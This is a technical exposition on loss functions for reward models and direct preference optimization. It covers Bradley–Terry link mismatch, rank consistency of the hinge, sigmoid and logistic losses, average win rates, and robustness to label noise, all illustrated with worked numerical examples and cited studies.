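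*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this obstacle. If the model could give every pair its own score, the logistic loss would recover each pair's log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)). A reward model can reproduce those log-odds only if they sum to zero around every triangle of responses. The paper calls this sum the curl, and its size in this example is 0.42. Wills and colleagues prove that the average squared curl is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Under additional conditions that keep the true and fitted probabilities away from 0 and 1, a positive average implies a minimum excess loss that a larger network cannot reduce. Cyclic preferences always violate the triangle condition, and consistent preferences can violate it too, as they do in this example.

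When no reward fits every pair, minimizing the logistic loss gives the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this. The fitted rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developer collects. With equal data on all three pairs above, they are 0, 1.73 and 3.46, which are proportional to the true rewards only because the true rewards are evenly spaced.

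With true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, as in the earlier policy example, the fitted rewards are 0, 1.69 and 5.56. The upper gap is 2.3 times the lower one, when it should be 2 times. This error is very hard to detect from the data, because every fitted probability is within 0.3 percentage points of the true one and the average loss is only 0.0004 above the lowest value an unrestricted model could reach.

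The harm from confusing the normal and logistic links depends on how the developer sets β. At a fixed β = 1, the true objective falls from 2.07 to 1.97, because the fitted rewards are too large and the policy moves too far. With a KL budget of 0.57, the confusion hardly matters. The policy produces the three responses 4.5%, 11.0% and 84.5% of the time, compared with 4.2%, 11.4% and 84.4% under the true reward. The confusion matters more when reward gaps vary widely between prompts. A true gap of 1 becomes 1.67 and a true gap of 4 becomes 10.4, so the ratio between them grows from 4 to more than 6, and prompts with extreme gaps use too much of the KL budget.

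Typical datasets make the mismatch even harder to notice. If each response appears in only one comparison, the data contain no triangles, so a flexible network can fit a gap of 1.67 for one prompt and 3.76 for another without contradiction.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the compromise on synthetic data. They trained small networks on preferences that follow Bradley–Terry and on altered preferences that do not, but that have the same closest Bradley–Terry model. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points with the Bradley–Terry preferences, but only to 6.6 points with the altered ones.

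They also identify a way of collecting data that makes the logistic link correct by construction. If, for each prompt, one process generates the preferred response and another independently generates the rejected one, the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between the first process's probability of producing the response and the second's. A developer still has to decide whether that ratio is worth maximizing. The independence fails if, for example, someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. A developer who can't justify a link in advance can try to estimate it from the comparisons, as *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* proposes.

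### Why large gaps are fragile

Even with the correct link, large gaps are hard to estimate because the inverse link is steep near certainty. Under Bradley–Terry, its slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), so a small error in the probability produces an error in the gap about 4 times as large at p = 0.5, 101 times as large at 0.99 and 1,001 times as large at 0.999.

More labels help, but pairs with p near 0 or 1 need many more of them. With n labels on a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). For 1,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 0.32 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.999, where only about one annotator in 1,000 chooses the worse response, it is about 1.

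Collecting more labels doesn't reduce systematic errors. Suppose annotators press the wrong button 1% of the time. A true gap of 1 then appears as 0.98, which is harmless, but a true gap of 7 appears as 4.5. Even when all annotators prefer the same response, 1% of their labels favor the other one, so no gap can appear larger than 4.6, and this can hide the difference between a bad response and a disastrous one.

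At p = 1, no finite score gap minimizes the logistic loss. This matters in practice because, with one label per pair, every observed share is 0 or 1, and the gaps stay finite only because the network has to fit similar pairs together. The squared loss avoids this problem because its best gap is 2p − 1, so certainty corresponds to a gap of 1 and an error in the probability only doubles in the gap. But it also compresses large gaps. If annotators follow Bradley–Terry and the loss fits each pair separately, true gaps of 3 and 6 become 0.91 and 0.995.

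Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses with similar rewards, which suits a developer who needs to know the size of the gaps between rewards. When only the order matters, Pukdee and colleagues find that large gaps make learning easier. In a synthetic task, they replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest gaps. Networks trained on the new comparisons ranked responses more accurately, especially when data were scarce.

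### What a neural network recovers from finite data

The results so far about the best score assume unlimited data. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural Bradley–Terry model approaches the true preference probabilities, and hence the true reward up to a constant, as the number n of comparisons grows. Their theorem assumes that

- annotators follow Bradley–Terry, and the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and response;
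- preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1;
- the network is sparse, has bounded weights and grows suitably with n;
- training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

The divergence between the true and predicted probabilities then shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors and the network's depth, at the rate

n^(−(1 + α)s/((1 + α)s + d)),

where s measures the smoothness of the reward and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when extreme probabilities are rarer. The corresponding bound on the error in a reward gap contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), so it is weakest for extreme pairs. It also covers only "a large subset of the embedding space", not every pair.

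The rate is very slow when the dimension d is large. With s = 2 and α = 1, halving the bound on the divergence takes 64 times as much data for a 20-dimensional embedding and 2^501 times as much for a 2,000-dimensional one. The theorem shows that the logistic loss has the right target, but it doesn't explain why reward models work with the amounts of data that developers have. An explanation would need further assumptions, such as that the reward depends on only a few directions in the embedding.

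Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove a more pessimistic result in *Mind the Gap*. If a network class must give some pairs of responses nearly equal rewards, no bound on the excess of a standard loss can give a useful guarantee about ranking errors across all possible data. In their counterexample, annotators always prefer one of two nearly identical responses. No network in the class can separate the two rewards by much, so a network that ranks the pair wrongly has almost the lowest possible loss. This is consistent with the theorem of Sun and colleagues, who assume a smooth reward and few extreme probabilities, but it shows how much their theorem relies on those assumptions.

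Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to require a margin between the two rewards, with a larger margin for responses that differ more in meaning. A model trained this way won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons. But a margin changes the link built into the loss. If a developer subtracts a fixed margin of 1 from the argument of the logistic loss, the best scores for the three blue-sky pairs rise from 0.50, 1.00 and 1.50 to 0.89, 1.65 and 2.30. The smaller scores grow proportionally more than the larger ones, so rescaling can't undo the change.

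The comparisons also have to cover the differences that matter when the reward is used. Pukdee and colleagues measure this coverage, which they call connectivity. To test the measure on real preference data, they trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and evaluated them on the general instructions in one of these, UltraFeedback. Training on HH-RLHF gave larger reward gaps than training on SHP but much lower connectivity, and the model ranked 74.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 78.4% for SHP. A low loss on the training distribution is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right reward gaps between responses of a different kind.

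### Other proper losses for direct preference optimization

The same choices arise in methods that train the policy directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, break DPO into three parts and generalize each:

- a proper loss that determines the penalty for leaving the reference policy, with the log loss giving the Kullback–Leibler divergence;
- an increasing link function that describes how people choose, which may leave some probability for declining to choose;
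- a strictly proper loss that compares the predicted probabilities with the annotators' choices.

Zhou and colleagues' main theorem is that, for any loss ℓ that strictly decreases as the gap v grows and any strictly increasing link F, there is a strictly proper loss whose penalty c₁ for one of the two outcomes satisfies c₁(F(v)) = ℓ(v). They conclude that a developer can combine any such ℓ with any choice model in their framework, and that ℓ needn't be convex.

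The theorem doesn't guarantee that training recovers the right gaps. It matches ℓ to c₁ only, and Reid and Williamson show that properness then fixes the other penalty, c₀, up to a constant. When the annotator chooses b, DPO-style training instead applies ℓ to the reversed gap, −v. This agrees with c₀ only if F is the link that the implied-probability formula gives for ℓ. A developer who trains with the logistic loss on annotators with a normal link still gets the distorted gaps of 1.67 and 3.76.

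Zhou and colleagues are right that a loss need not be convex to be proper. For example, the loss (1 − σ(z))² applies squared error to the logistic link. It is convex only while the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is above 1/3, but its implied probability is exactly σ(v). It therefore recovers the same gaps as the logistic loss when annotators follow Bradley–Terry. Its gradient is also small on pairs that the model ranks opposite to the annotator by a wide margin, which limits the influence of a wrong label.

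Reid and Williamson prove that, for any single pair, the expected value of such a composite loss rises as the score moves away from the correct value in either direction. They warn that a sum over many pairs can still have local minima. Convexity of the loss rules these out for a linear reward model, but not for a neural network, whose training problem isn't convex in the weights even with the logistic loss.

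The non-convex loss that Zhou and colleagues tested is less suitable for recovering gaps. It equals the exponential loss e^(−z) down to z = log(2/a) and flattens towards a ceiling of a below that. By Reid and Williamson's formula, the implied probability is σ(2v) for small gaps but never exceeds a²/(a² + 4), which is 0.69 for a = 3, 0.90 for a = 6 and 0.96 for a = 10. For any pair with a more extreme preference, the best score gap is infinite. In the blue-sky example with a = 3, this would happen for both B over C and A over C.

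Zhou and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for 200 steps with each version and compared it with one trained on the exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the non-convex loss won 53.0% of comparisons at a = 3, 54.5% at a = 6 and 44.6% at a = 10. The a = 10 version is the closest to the exponential loss, differing only when the model ranks a pair wrongly by more than 1.6. Yet its win rate was the furthest from 50%, which suggests that much of the variation was noise.

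## Choose a loss that keeps only the order

Best-of-n sampling and optimization of the calibrated reward use only the order of the responses. A developer who relies on these methods does not need preference probabilities and can choose a loss for other reasons, such as its resistance to wrong labels. The loss must still be chosen with care, because several common losses pick the more likely winner of any single pair but produce a reward that ties or reverses two responses.

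### Classification-calibrated losses

For a pair with preference probability η and reward gap v, the expected loss is η·ℓ(v) + (1 − η)·ℓ(−v). A loss is classification-calibrated if, for each η other than 1/2, the expected loss stays at least some fixed amount above its lowest value whenever the gap is zero or has the wrong sign. A convex ℓ is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at 0. The slope of the expected loss at v = 0 is (2η − 1)·ℓ′(0), so if η is above 1/2, the expected loss falls as the gap moves from 0 towards the likelier winner.

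Nishimori and colleagues state a theorem that the reward minimizing a classification-calibrated loss is rank-preserving. They assume that annotators choose the truly better response more than half of the time, that every pair can appear in the data, and that a reward with the lowest possible loss exists. Since optimizing a rank-preserving reward improves the policy, they conclude that a wide range of losses is suitable for policy optimization. They classify seven of them:

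| Loss | ℓ(z) | Convex | Symmetric | Recovers preference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | yes | no | yes |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | yes | no | yes |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | yes | no | yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | yes | no | no |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | yes | yes | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | no | yes | no |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | no | yes | no |

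A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same number for every z, a property that helps with label noise.

The proof sketch considers each pair separately. A classification-calibrated loss gives the fitted gap the same sign as 2η − 1, which has the same sign as the true gap, so the fitted and true gaps agree in sign. The first step is correct for a model that can score every pair independently, but a reward model can't do this, because its gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In their appendix, Nishimori and colleagues justify the step with a theorem about binary classifiers by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. That theorem applies only if the loss approaches the lowest value that any function of the pair can reach, so the proof assumes that a single reward can minimize the loss on every pair at once. The logistic loss meets this assumption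 when annotators follow Bradley–Terry, but the hinge loss often doesn't.

### How the hinge loss ties two responses

Suppose annotators choose a over b 70% of the time, b over c 60% and a over c 77.8%, and the data contain the three pairs equally often. These preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with reward gaps of 0.85 between a and b and 0.41 between b and c.

The hinge loss for each pair alone is lowest at a gap of 1. But the three gaps can't all be 1, because if a is 1 above b and b is 1 above c, then a is 2 above c. The table compares three candidate rewards.

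| Gap a − b | Gap b − c | Loss on a and b | Loss on b and c | Loss on a and c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.661 | 0.919 | 0.501 | 2.081 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 2.067 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.444 | 2.044 |

The last row minimizes the loss, and it ties b with c although 60% of annotators prefer b. Lowering the reward of c by a small amount t from this tie reduces the loss on b and c by 0.2t. But the gap between a and c then exceeds 1, so the loss from the 77.8% who chose a stays the same. The loss from the 22.2% who chose c rises by 0.222t, so the total goes up. Moving a or b also raises the total, and because the hinge loss is convex, no other reward does better.

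Neither more data nor a larger network would break this tie. The damage is limited because the covariance argument for policy improvement still works when some responses tie. But KL-regularized optimization does not change the odds between b and c, and best-of-n sampling provides no basis for choosing b over c.

Ranking researchers have known about this failure for years. In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, Gao and Zhou (2012) study items that are each positive with some probability, and train on pairs of one positive and one negative item. Given that exactly one item in a pair is positive, the probability that it is the first is σ of the difference in the items' log-odds. This is Bradley–Terry with the log-odds as the reward, so their results are directly relevant to reward models. They prove that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the right order.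 The hinge loss and the absolute loss |1 − z| can fail to recover it even with unlimited data. Their proof for the hinge loss also uses three items, and the lower two end up tied. If every label is certain, the hinge loss does recover the order, because gaps of 1 or more then give every pair zero loss.

Gao and Zhou also give a sufficient condition, which is that the loss is convex, differentiable everywhere and never increasing, with a negative slope at 0. The logistic and exponential losses qualify, and the hinge loss fails only because of its kink at z = 1. They repair it by replacing the kink with a short parabola between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In the example, ε = 0.1 gives gaps of 0.96 and 0.14, which are in the right order. However, the gap between b and c is about 1.4ε, so if the parabola is narrow, sampling noise can easily hide the gap.

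The reason the condition works doesn't depend on Bradley–Terry. Suppose annotators follow some link function, all pairs appear equally often, and a is truly better than b but has a fitted reward no higher than b's. At the minimum, a small change in either reward can't lower the loss. But a beats every other response more often than b does, and its fitted reward is no higher. With a convex, non-increasing loss, a's wins therefore pull its reward up harder than b's wins pull up b's, and a's losses push its reward down less. These upward and downward pulls can't cancel for both rewards at once, so the fitted order can't be wrong at the minimum.

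Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, prove a more negative result for a more general problem, in which each judgment can carry its own weight and pairs can appear with any frequency. No convex pairwise loss of the usual form, including the logistic loss, guarantees the ranking with the least disagreement. Finding that ranking is computationally intractable in general, but the losses fail even in a "low-noise" setting where it is easy. In that setting, whenever judgments favor i over j and j over k, the net preference for i over k is at least as large as the other two net preferences combined. Subtracting a margin that depends on the weight doesn't prevent the failure.

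Their theorem shows that each loss fails on some distribution, so any guarantee requires an assumption about the annotators or about which pairs the developer collects. This is consistent with the success of the logistic loss under Bradley–Terry. Duchi and colleagues propose combining many judgments on the same query into complete scores before fitting a model. That is hard with reward-model data, where a response typically appears in only one comparison.

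### Ranking by average win rate

*Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) traces the trouble to the nonlinear function that a convex loss applies to the difference between two items. Averaging first avoids it. The average win rate of a response is its mean preference probability against a fixed set of comparison responses, which voting theorists call the Borda score:

W(a) = (1/m)·Σ_c η(a,c),

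where the sum runs over all m responses in the set and a comparison of a with itself counts as 1/2. In the example, W is 0.659 for a, 0.467 for b and 0.374 for c.

If annotators follow any link function F, then the average win rate W(a) is the average of F(r(a) − r(c)) over the comparison set. This average increases with r(a), so W(a) is a monotone transformation of the true reward, and computing it doesn't require knowing F. The transformation depends on the comparison set, so it usually differs between prompts.

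Several fitting methods turn out to rank by average win rate when all pairs of responses to a prompt appear equally often. For the squared loss, the expected loss on a pair is (v − (2η − 1))² plus a constant, so the fitted gaps should be as close as possible to 2η − 1. Setting the slope with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ_c (r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c (2η(a,c) − 1).

If the rewards sum to zero, the left-hand side is m·r(a), so r(a) = 2W(a) − 1. The fitted reward is a straight-line function of the average win rate, even though no squared-loss fit can match all three pairs in the example.

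The unhinged loss 1 − z gives the same ranking if a penalty on the size of the rewards is added. Its expected value on a pair is 1 − (2η − 1)·v, and summing over pairs gives a constant minus m·Σ r(a)·(2W(a) − 1). Without a penalty, this sum can fall without limit, even for some rewards with the wrong order. With the penalty (λ/2)·Σ r(a)², the minimum is at r(a) = m·(2W(a) − 1)/λ. The squared loss (1 − z)² equals 2(1 − z) + z² − 1, which is twice the unhinged loss plus a penalty on the squared gap, minus a constant.

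The average win rate can also be learned without training on pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) train an ordinary classifier on single responses in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their work on Bradley–Terry. Each comparison yields two training examples, the chosen response labeled "win" and the rejected one labeled "loss". The classifier learns the probability that a response wins, averaged over the responses it is compared with, and its log-odds serve as the reward. The method needs no special architecture for pairs, so any off-the-shelf classifier will work.

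The logistic loss belongs here too, even when the annotators' link isn't logistic. Setting its slope with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c η(a,c).

The right-hand side is m·W(a), and the left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher fitted reward. A developer who collects balanced comparisons and needs only the order can use the logistic loss without worrying about whether the link is correct.

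The derivation holds for any preferences, which gives a second counterexample to the theorem of Nishimori and colleagues. Suppose a beats both b and c 55% of the time, while b beats c 95% of the time. A majority prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, so the theorem's assumptions hold with a as the best response. But the average win rates are 0.53 for a and 0.63 for b, and the logistic loss ranks b first. No single reward and link function could produce these preferences, because a would have to beat c more often than b does. They could still occur when annotators care about different things, and the developer then has to decide whether to favor a narrow majority or a high average win rate.

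The average win rate also distorts the gaps between rewards. The distortion is slight in the running example because the rewards are close together. With true rewards of 0, 1 and 6 under Bradley–Terry, the upper gap is 5 times the lower one in reward but only 2.7 times in average win rate.

### When unbalanced comparisons break the order

A response's average win rate depends on which opponents it faced. Suppose annotators compare a with b 900 times, b with c 100 times, and never a with c. If b wins 33% of its comparisons and c wins 40%, the independent classifier ranks c above b, although annotators prefer b to c. The win rate of b is lower because most of its comparisons were against a, which is stronger than c. The penalized unhinged loss also ranks c above b, because it adds up wins minus losses. The logistic loss still recovers the true reward gaps of 0.85 between a and b and 0.41 between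 b and c, because these preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

The squared loss also gets this case right, but it can produce the wrong order when comparisons are indirect. For example, four responses might have true rewards of 0, 2, 3 and 4 under Bradley–Terry, with annotators comparing only three pairs: the best with the worst, the third-best with the worst, and the second-best with the third-best. The squared loss puts the best response 0.96 above the worst but the second-best 0.76 + 0.46 = 1.22 above the worst, so it ranks the second-best first. This happens because the squared loss compresses large gaps, so the two moderate gaps add up to more than the single large one.

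The same thing happens in the opposite direction if the loss is logistic and annotators follow the normal link. A response with a true reward of 2, connected to the bottom response by two comparisons that each span a gap of 1, gets a fitted reward of 3.34. A response with a true reward of 1.9 that is compared directly with the bottom response gets 3.52.

The practical safeguard is to draw both responses in each pair independently from the same policy. Each response then faces the same mix of opponents on average, so its average win rate measures how well it performs against that policy. If a dataset mainly pairs strong models with strong models and weak ones with weak ones, responses face different mixes of opponents and their win rates may not be comparable.

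### Why the sigmoid loss doesn't fix a scale

The sigmoid loss avoids the conflict between pairs, but no finite reward minimizes it. If a reward orders all responses correctly, doubling it widens every gap in the right direction, which lowers the expected loss on every pair. In the running example, the average loss is 0.415 at the true rewards, 0.363 when they are doubled and 0.309 when they are multiplied by ten. As the multiplier grows, the loss approaches 0.307, the average share of annotators in the minority.

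Large gaps bring all pairs to their individual limits at the same time, so the assumption in the proof by Nishimori and colleagues holds here, and the sigmoid loss recovers the majority's order. The ramp loss does too. It is flat beyond a gap of 1, so any reward that separates neighbouring responses by at least 1 in the right direction minimizes it. The table shows the results for the running example.

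| Method | Gap a − b | Gap b − c |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss (equal to the true gaps) | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Squared loss | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Unhinged loss with penalty λ | 1.16/λ | 0.56/λ |
| Independent classifier | 1.24 | 0.59 |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 0 |
| Ramp loss | any value from 1 up | any value from 1 up |
| Sigmoid loss | infinite | infinite |

In practice, the sigmoid loss yields finite rewards because weight decay, a cap on the network's output, the learning rate or the end of training stops them from growing. In one experiment, Nishimori and colleagues cap the output between -20 and 20. Two training runs that differ only in length can produce the same order with very different reward gaps, so a penalty strength tuned for one reward model doesn't carry over to the next.

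This matters more for methods that train the policy directly. Nishimori and colleagues put DPO's implicit reward into a symmetric loss and call the method symmetric preference optimization (SymPO). With the sigmoid loss, the loss is lowest when the gaps in implicit reward are infinite, which means the policy always gives the best response to each prompt. This policy is optimal for every β, so the amount of training limits how far the policy moves, and the KL penalty no longer does.

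The guarantee also concerns the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. For small gaps the sigmoid loss is almost linear and behaves like the unhinged loss. For large gaps it effectively counts wrongly ordered pairs, and Duchi and colleagues show that minimizing this kind of count is intractable in general. The sigmoid loss's gradient nearly vanishes on pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin, so training tends to leave them uncorrected. At z = −5 its slope is −0.007, compared with −0.993 for the logistic loss.

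### What symmetric losses do under label noise

The same weak gradient is an advantage if the label, not the model, is wrong. Suppose every label flips with probability ε, whatever the responses. Write R for a reward's expected loss on clean labels. On a flipped label the loss is ℓ(−z) instead of ℓ(z), and for a symmetric loss ℓ(−z) = K − ℓ(z). The expected loss on noisy labels is therefore

(1 − ε)·R + ε·(K − R) = (1 − 2ε)·R + ε·K.

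For any ε below 1/2, this increases with R, so whichever of two rewards has the lower loss on clean labels also has the lower loss on noisy ones. This holds for any two rewards, including poor ones, so it helps even when the network can't represent the true reward.

The logistic loss has no such property. Suppose all annotators agree on two pairs. One candidate reward ranks both correctly with gaps of 6, while a second ranks one correctly with a gap of 1 and the other incorrectly with a gap of 0.1. On clean labels, the average logistic loss is 0.002 for the first candidate and 0.53 for the second. When 20% of the labels are flipped, the losses become 1.20 and 0.62, so the second candidate has the lower loss despite its ranking error. This happens because each flipped label gives the first candidate a loss of about 6. Under the sigmoid loss, the first candidate still has the lower loss after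 the flips.

Random flips shrink the gaps that the logistic loss recovers, as the occasional wrong button presses do, and large gaps shrink proportionally more. At a flip rate of 20%, a preference probability of 0.9 appears as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

Random flips preserve the order of the preference probabilities, because the noisy probability, ε + (1 − 2ε)·η, still increases with η. The flips only replace the annotators' link function with a flatter one. By the average-win-rate argument, the logistic loss then keeps the right order on balanced comparisons, given enough data. The case for symmetric losses therefore depends on limited data and imperfect models. Symmetric losses also don't recover the gaps, even on clean labels.

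A developer who knows the flip rate has a better option than giving up the gaps. Applying the log loss to ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(v) builds the noise into the link and recovers the true gaps. Another correction, used in a variant of DPO called rDPO, replaces ℓ(z) with

((1 − ε)·ℓ(z) − ε·ℓ(−z))/(1 − 2ε),

whose average over random flips is exactly ℓ(z). Both need ε, and a single pair can't reveal it: a share of 0.74 fits a gap of 1.05 with careful annotators as well as a gap of 2.20 with 20% flips. *RE-PO* describes a method that estimates the reliability of labels during training. It alternates between inferring the probability that each label is correct and refitting the model with the labels weighted accordingly.

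Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to annotators who err more in one direction than in the other. If annotators tend to favor the response they see first, and the order is random, the two error rates average out to a single rate and the argument above applies. Their lemma depends on the random order but omits that condition.

Shuffling the responses doesn't help if the bias depends on their content. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always favors GPT-4's responses over those of an older model. Suppose 60% of annotators truly prefer the older model's response to some prompt, but 40% of these choose GPT-4's. The older model's response then receives only 36% of the choices, and every loss, symmetric or not, ranks the pair wrongly. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover noise that depends on the responses, which seems to exclude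 their own example. It also excludes the most common kind of error, since annotators make more mistakes on responses that are hard to tell apart.

Their guarantee also holds only with unlimited data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) analyses finite samples and describes how generalization worsens as the noise rate rises, for a family of losses that includes those of DPO, IPO and SLiC.

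### Experiments with flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The reward is the digit itself, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so an image of a 2 is preferred to an image of a 1 73% of the time. They trained small networks on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs and measured how often the network gave the larger digit the higher reward.

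Without added label flips, the logistic loss reached 89.8%, the ramp loss 92.2% and the sigmoid loss 91.2%. With 40% of the labels flipped, they reached 58.3%, 70.8% and 68.8%. The logistic loss would still find the right order with unlimited data, so its drop comes from the finite sample, and 100 passes over the same pairs give a network many chances to memorize wrong labels. The unhinged loss satisfies the same symmetry condition but reached only 77.7% without added flips and 61.6% at the highest noise level, so symmetry alone evidently doesn't make a loss good to train with.

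They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B, a small language model, on 20,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. The table gives the win rates in percent. ROPO is an earlier noise-robust method. They used only its loss, which is a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses.

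| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss did better than the logistic loss in all four columns, but much of its lead was there before any labels were flipped. With 40% of the labels flipped, the logistic loss scored 4.9 points lower on HH and 4.8 lower on UltraFeedback, while the sigmoid loss scored 3.7 and 2.6 lower. Robustness to the added flips therefore accounts for about one or two points of the sigmoid loss's lead. The ramp loss, which did best on the digits, was no better than DPO on HH at the highest noise level. rDPO also gained nothing over plain DPO, although it received the true flip rate.

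There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. All methods used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, although Tang and colleagues found that the best β differs considerably between losses. Each average covers ten random seeds, but these changed only the sampled responses, so the reported spread leaves out variation between training runs. The later journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drops "robust" from the title and describes performance under high noise as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods.

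### Order consistency and the classifier reward model

Sun and colleagues argue more broadly that a reward model only has to get the order right. They call a learned reward order-consistent if it ranks any two prompt-response pairs as the true reward does, even when the prompts differ. This condition is stronger than best-of-n sampling requires, and comparisons within a prompt can't establish it.

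The theoretical guarantee for the classifier is weak. If a model agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of the annotators' labels, it is guaranteed to order at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the pairs correctly, where κ is the share of pairs on which annotators aren't reliable enough. For a model that agrees with 99% of the labels, the guarantee covers at most 60% of the pairs, even with the most favorable choice of δ and ε. When 10% of the labels are wrong, no model could be expected to reach 99% agreement on new data. The average win rate is a better reason to trust the classifier.

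In over 12,000 runs with six base language models and two datasets, Sun and colleagues compared a Bradley–Terry network with two independent classifiers, one using the same kind of network and the other using boosted decision trees. An existing reward model replaced the annotators and chose the better response with probability σ(s·gap). Varying s made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. Each fitted reward then selected the best of 500 responses, and the annotating model scored that response.

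With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley–Terry was better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers were better above that. At a fixed and fairly high noise level, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The simulated annotators followed the logistic link at every noise level, so the Bradley–Terry model always had the right form. The classifiers still did better when labels were noisy, which suggests that the cruder target of an average win rate is easier to learn from scarce and noisy data.

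Sun and colleagues also let annotators compare responses to different prompts, which further improved the selected responses. The gain was largest when the two responses to one prompt were of similar quality, as they often are when a developer samples them at random. Comparing across prompts also helps the classifier, because every response is then compared against the same pool, so a single monotone transformation applies to every prompt. It is less clear how a human should compare responses to very different prompts, such as a good poem and a mediocre proof.

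Sun and colleagues chose best-of-500 sampling because it needs no tuning and because reinforcement learning would have taken too much compute for so many runs. But best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the rewards, so this test can't detect harm from wrong gaps between them. The results therefore support the classifier for best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, but they don't show whether it is better for KL-regularized optimization. The classifier's gaps depend on the opponents in the data, and a developer who puts its rewards into exp(r/β) would be relying on gap sizes that nobody has tested.

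## Fit a reward when the link function is unknown

A developer who optimizes with a KL budget needs to know the reward gaps up to a common scale, but may have no good reason to assume that annotators follow a logistic, normal or any other particular link. An order-preserving loss avoids this assumption but does not recover the gaps. If a single link of unknown shape describes every comparison, the developer can still recover them, because the developer can then also tell from the comparisons which gaps are larger.

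### Order within pairs and order across pairs

A preference probability above 1/2 shows which of two responses is better. This within-pair order leaves the reward free up to a monotone transformation. Comparing the probabilities of different pairs gives an across-pair order, from the most lopsided preference to the most even. If η(a,b) = F(r(a) − r(b)) with the same strictly increasing F for every pair, then

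η(a,b) > η(c,d) exactly when r(a) − r(b) > r(c) − r(d).

The two pairs can belong to different prompts.

In the earlier example, three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and distorted rewards of 0, 2.9 and 3. Both rewards order each pair the same way. But annotators prefer the best response to the middle one more often than the middle one to the worst (88% against 73% under Bradley–Terry, and 98% against 84% under the normal link). The distorted reward implies the opposite under every link, so a developer can reject it without knowing F.

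Economists long disputed whether choices could reveal anything beyond a ranking. As Baccelli and Mongin (2016) recount in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Pareto noticed in 1909 that a consumer might compare the change from one basket of goods to another with a different change, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Lange used them in 1934, and Alt soon supplied the axioms that Lange's argument lacked. Allen objected that choices can't express these comparisons, which left only introspection and questioning as evidence. Suppes and Winet, in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, later gave axioms under which comparisons of differences determine utility up to a linear transformation.

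Noisy choices offer a way around Allen's objection because error rates show which utility differences are larger, as *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) describes. Error rates can also rank two options that nobody has compared with each other. *Time will tell* (2018) proves that if x beats z more often than y beats z, then x is better than y, provided the noise has the same shape for every pair.

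### Why gaps that add up have fixed sizes

Kallus shows how the across-pair order can determine the sizes of the gaps. Suppose a fitted reward, combined with some link, reproduces every preference probability. Each probability then corresponds to one fitted gap and one true gap, so a single increasing function T turns fitted gaps into true ones. Now take three responses a, b and c to one prompt, with a fitted gap of u between a and b and of v between b and c. The fitted gap between a and c is u + v, and the true gaps must add up too:

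T(u) + T(v) = T(u + v).

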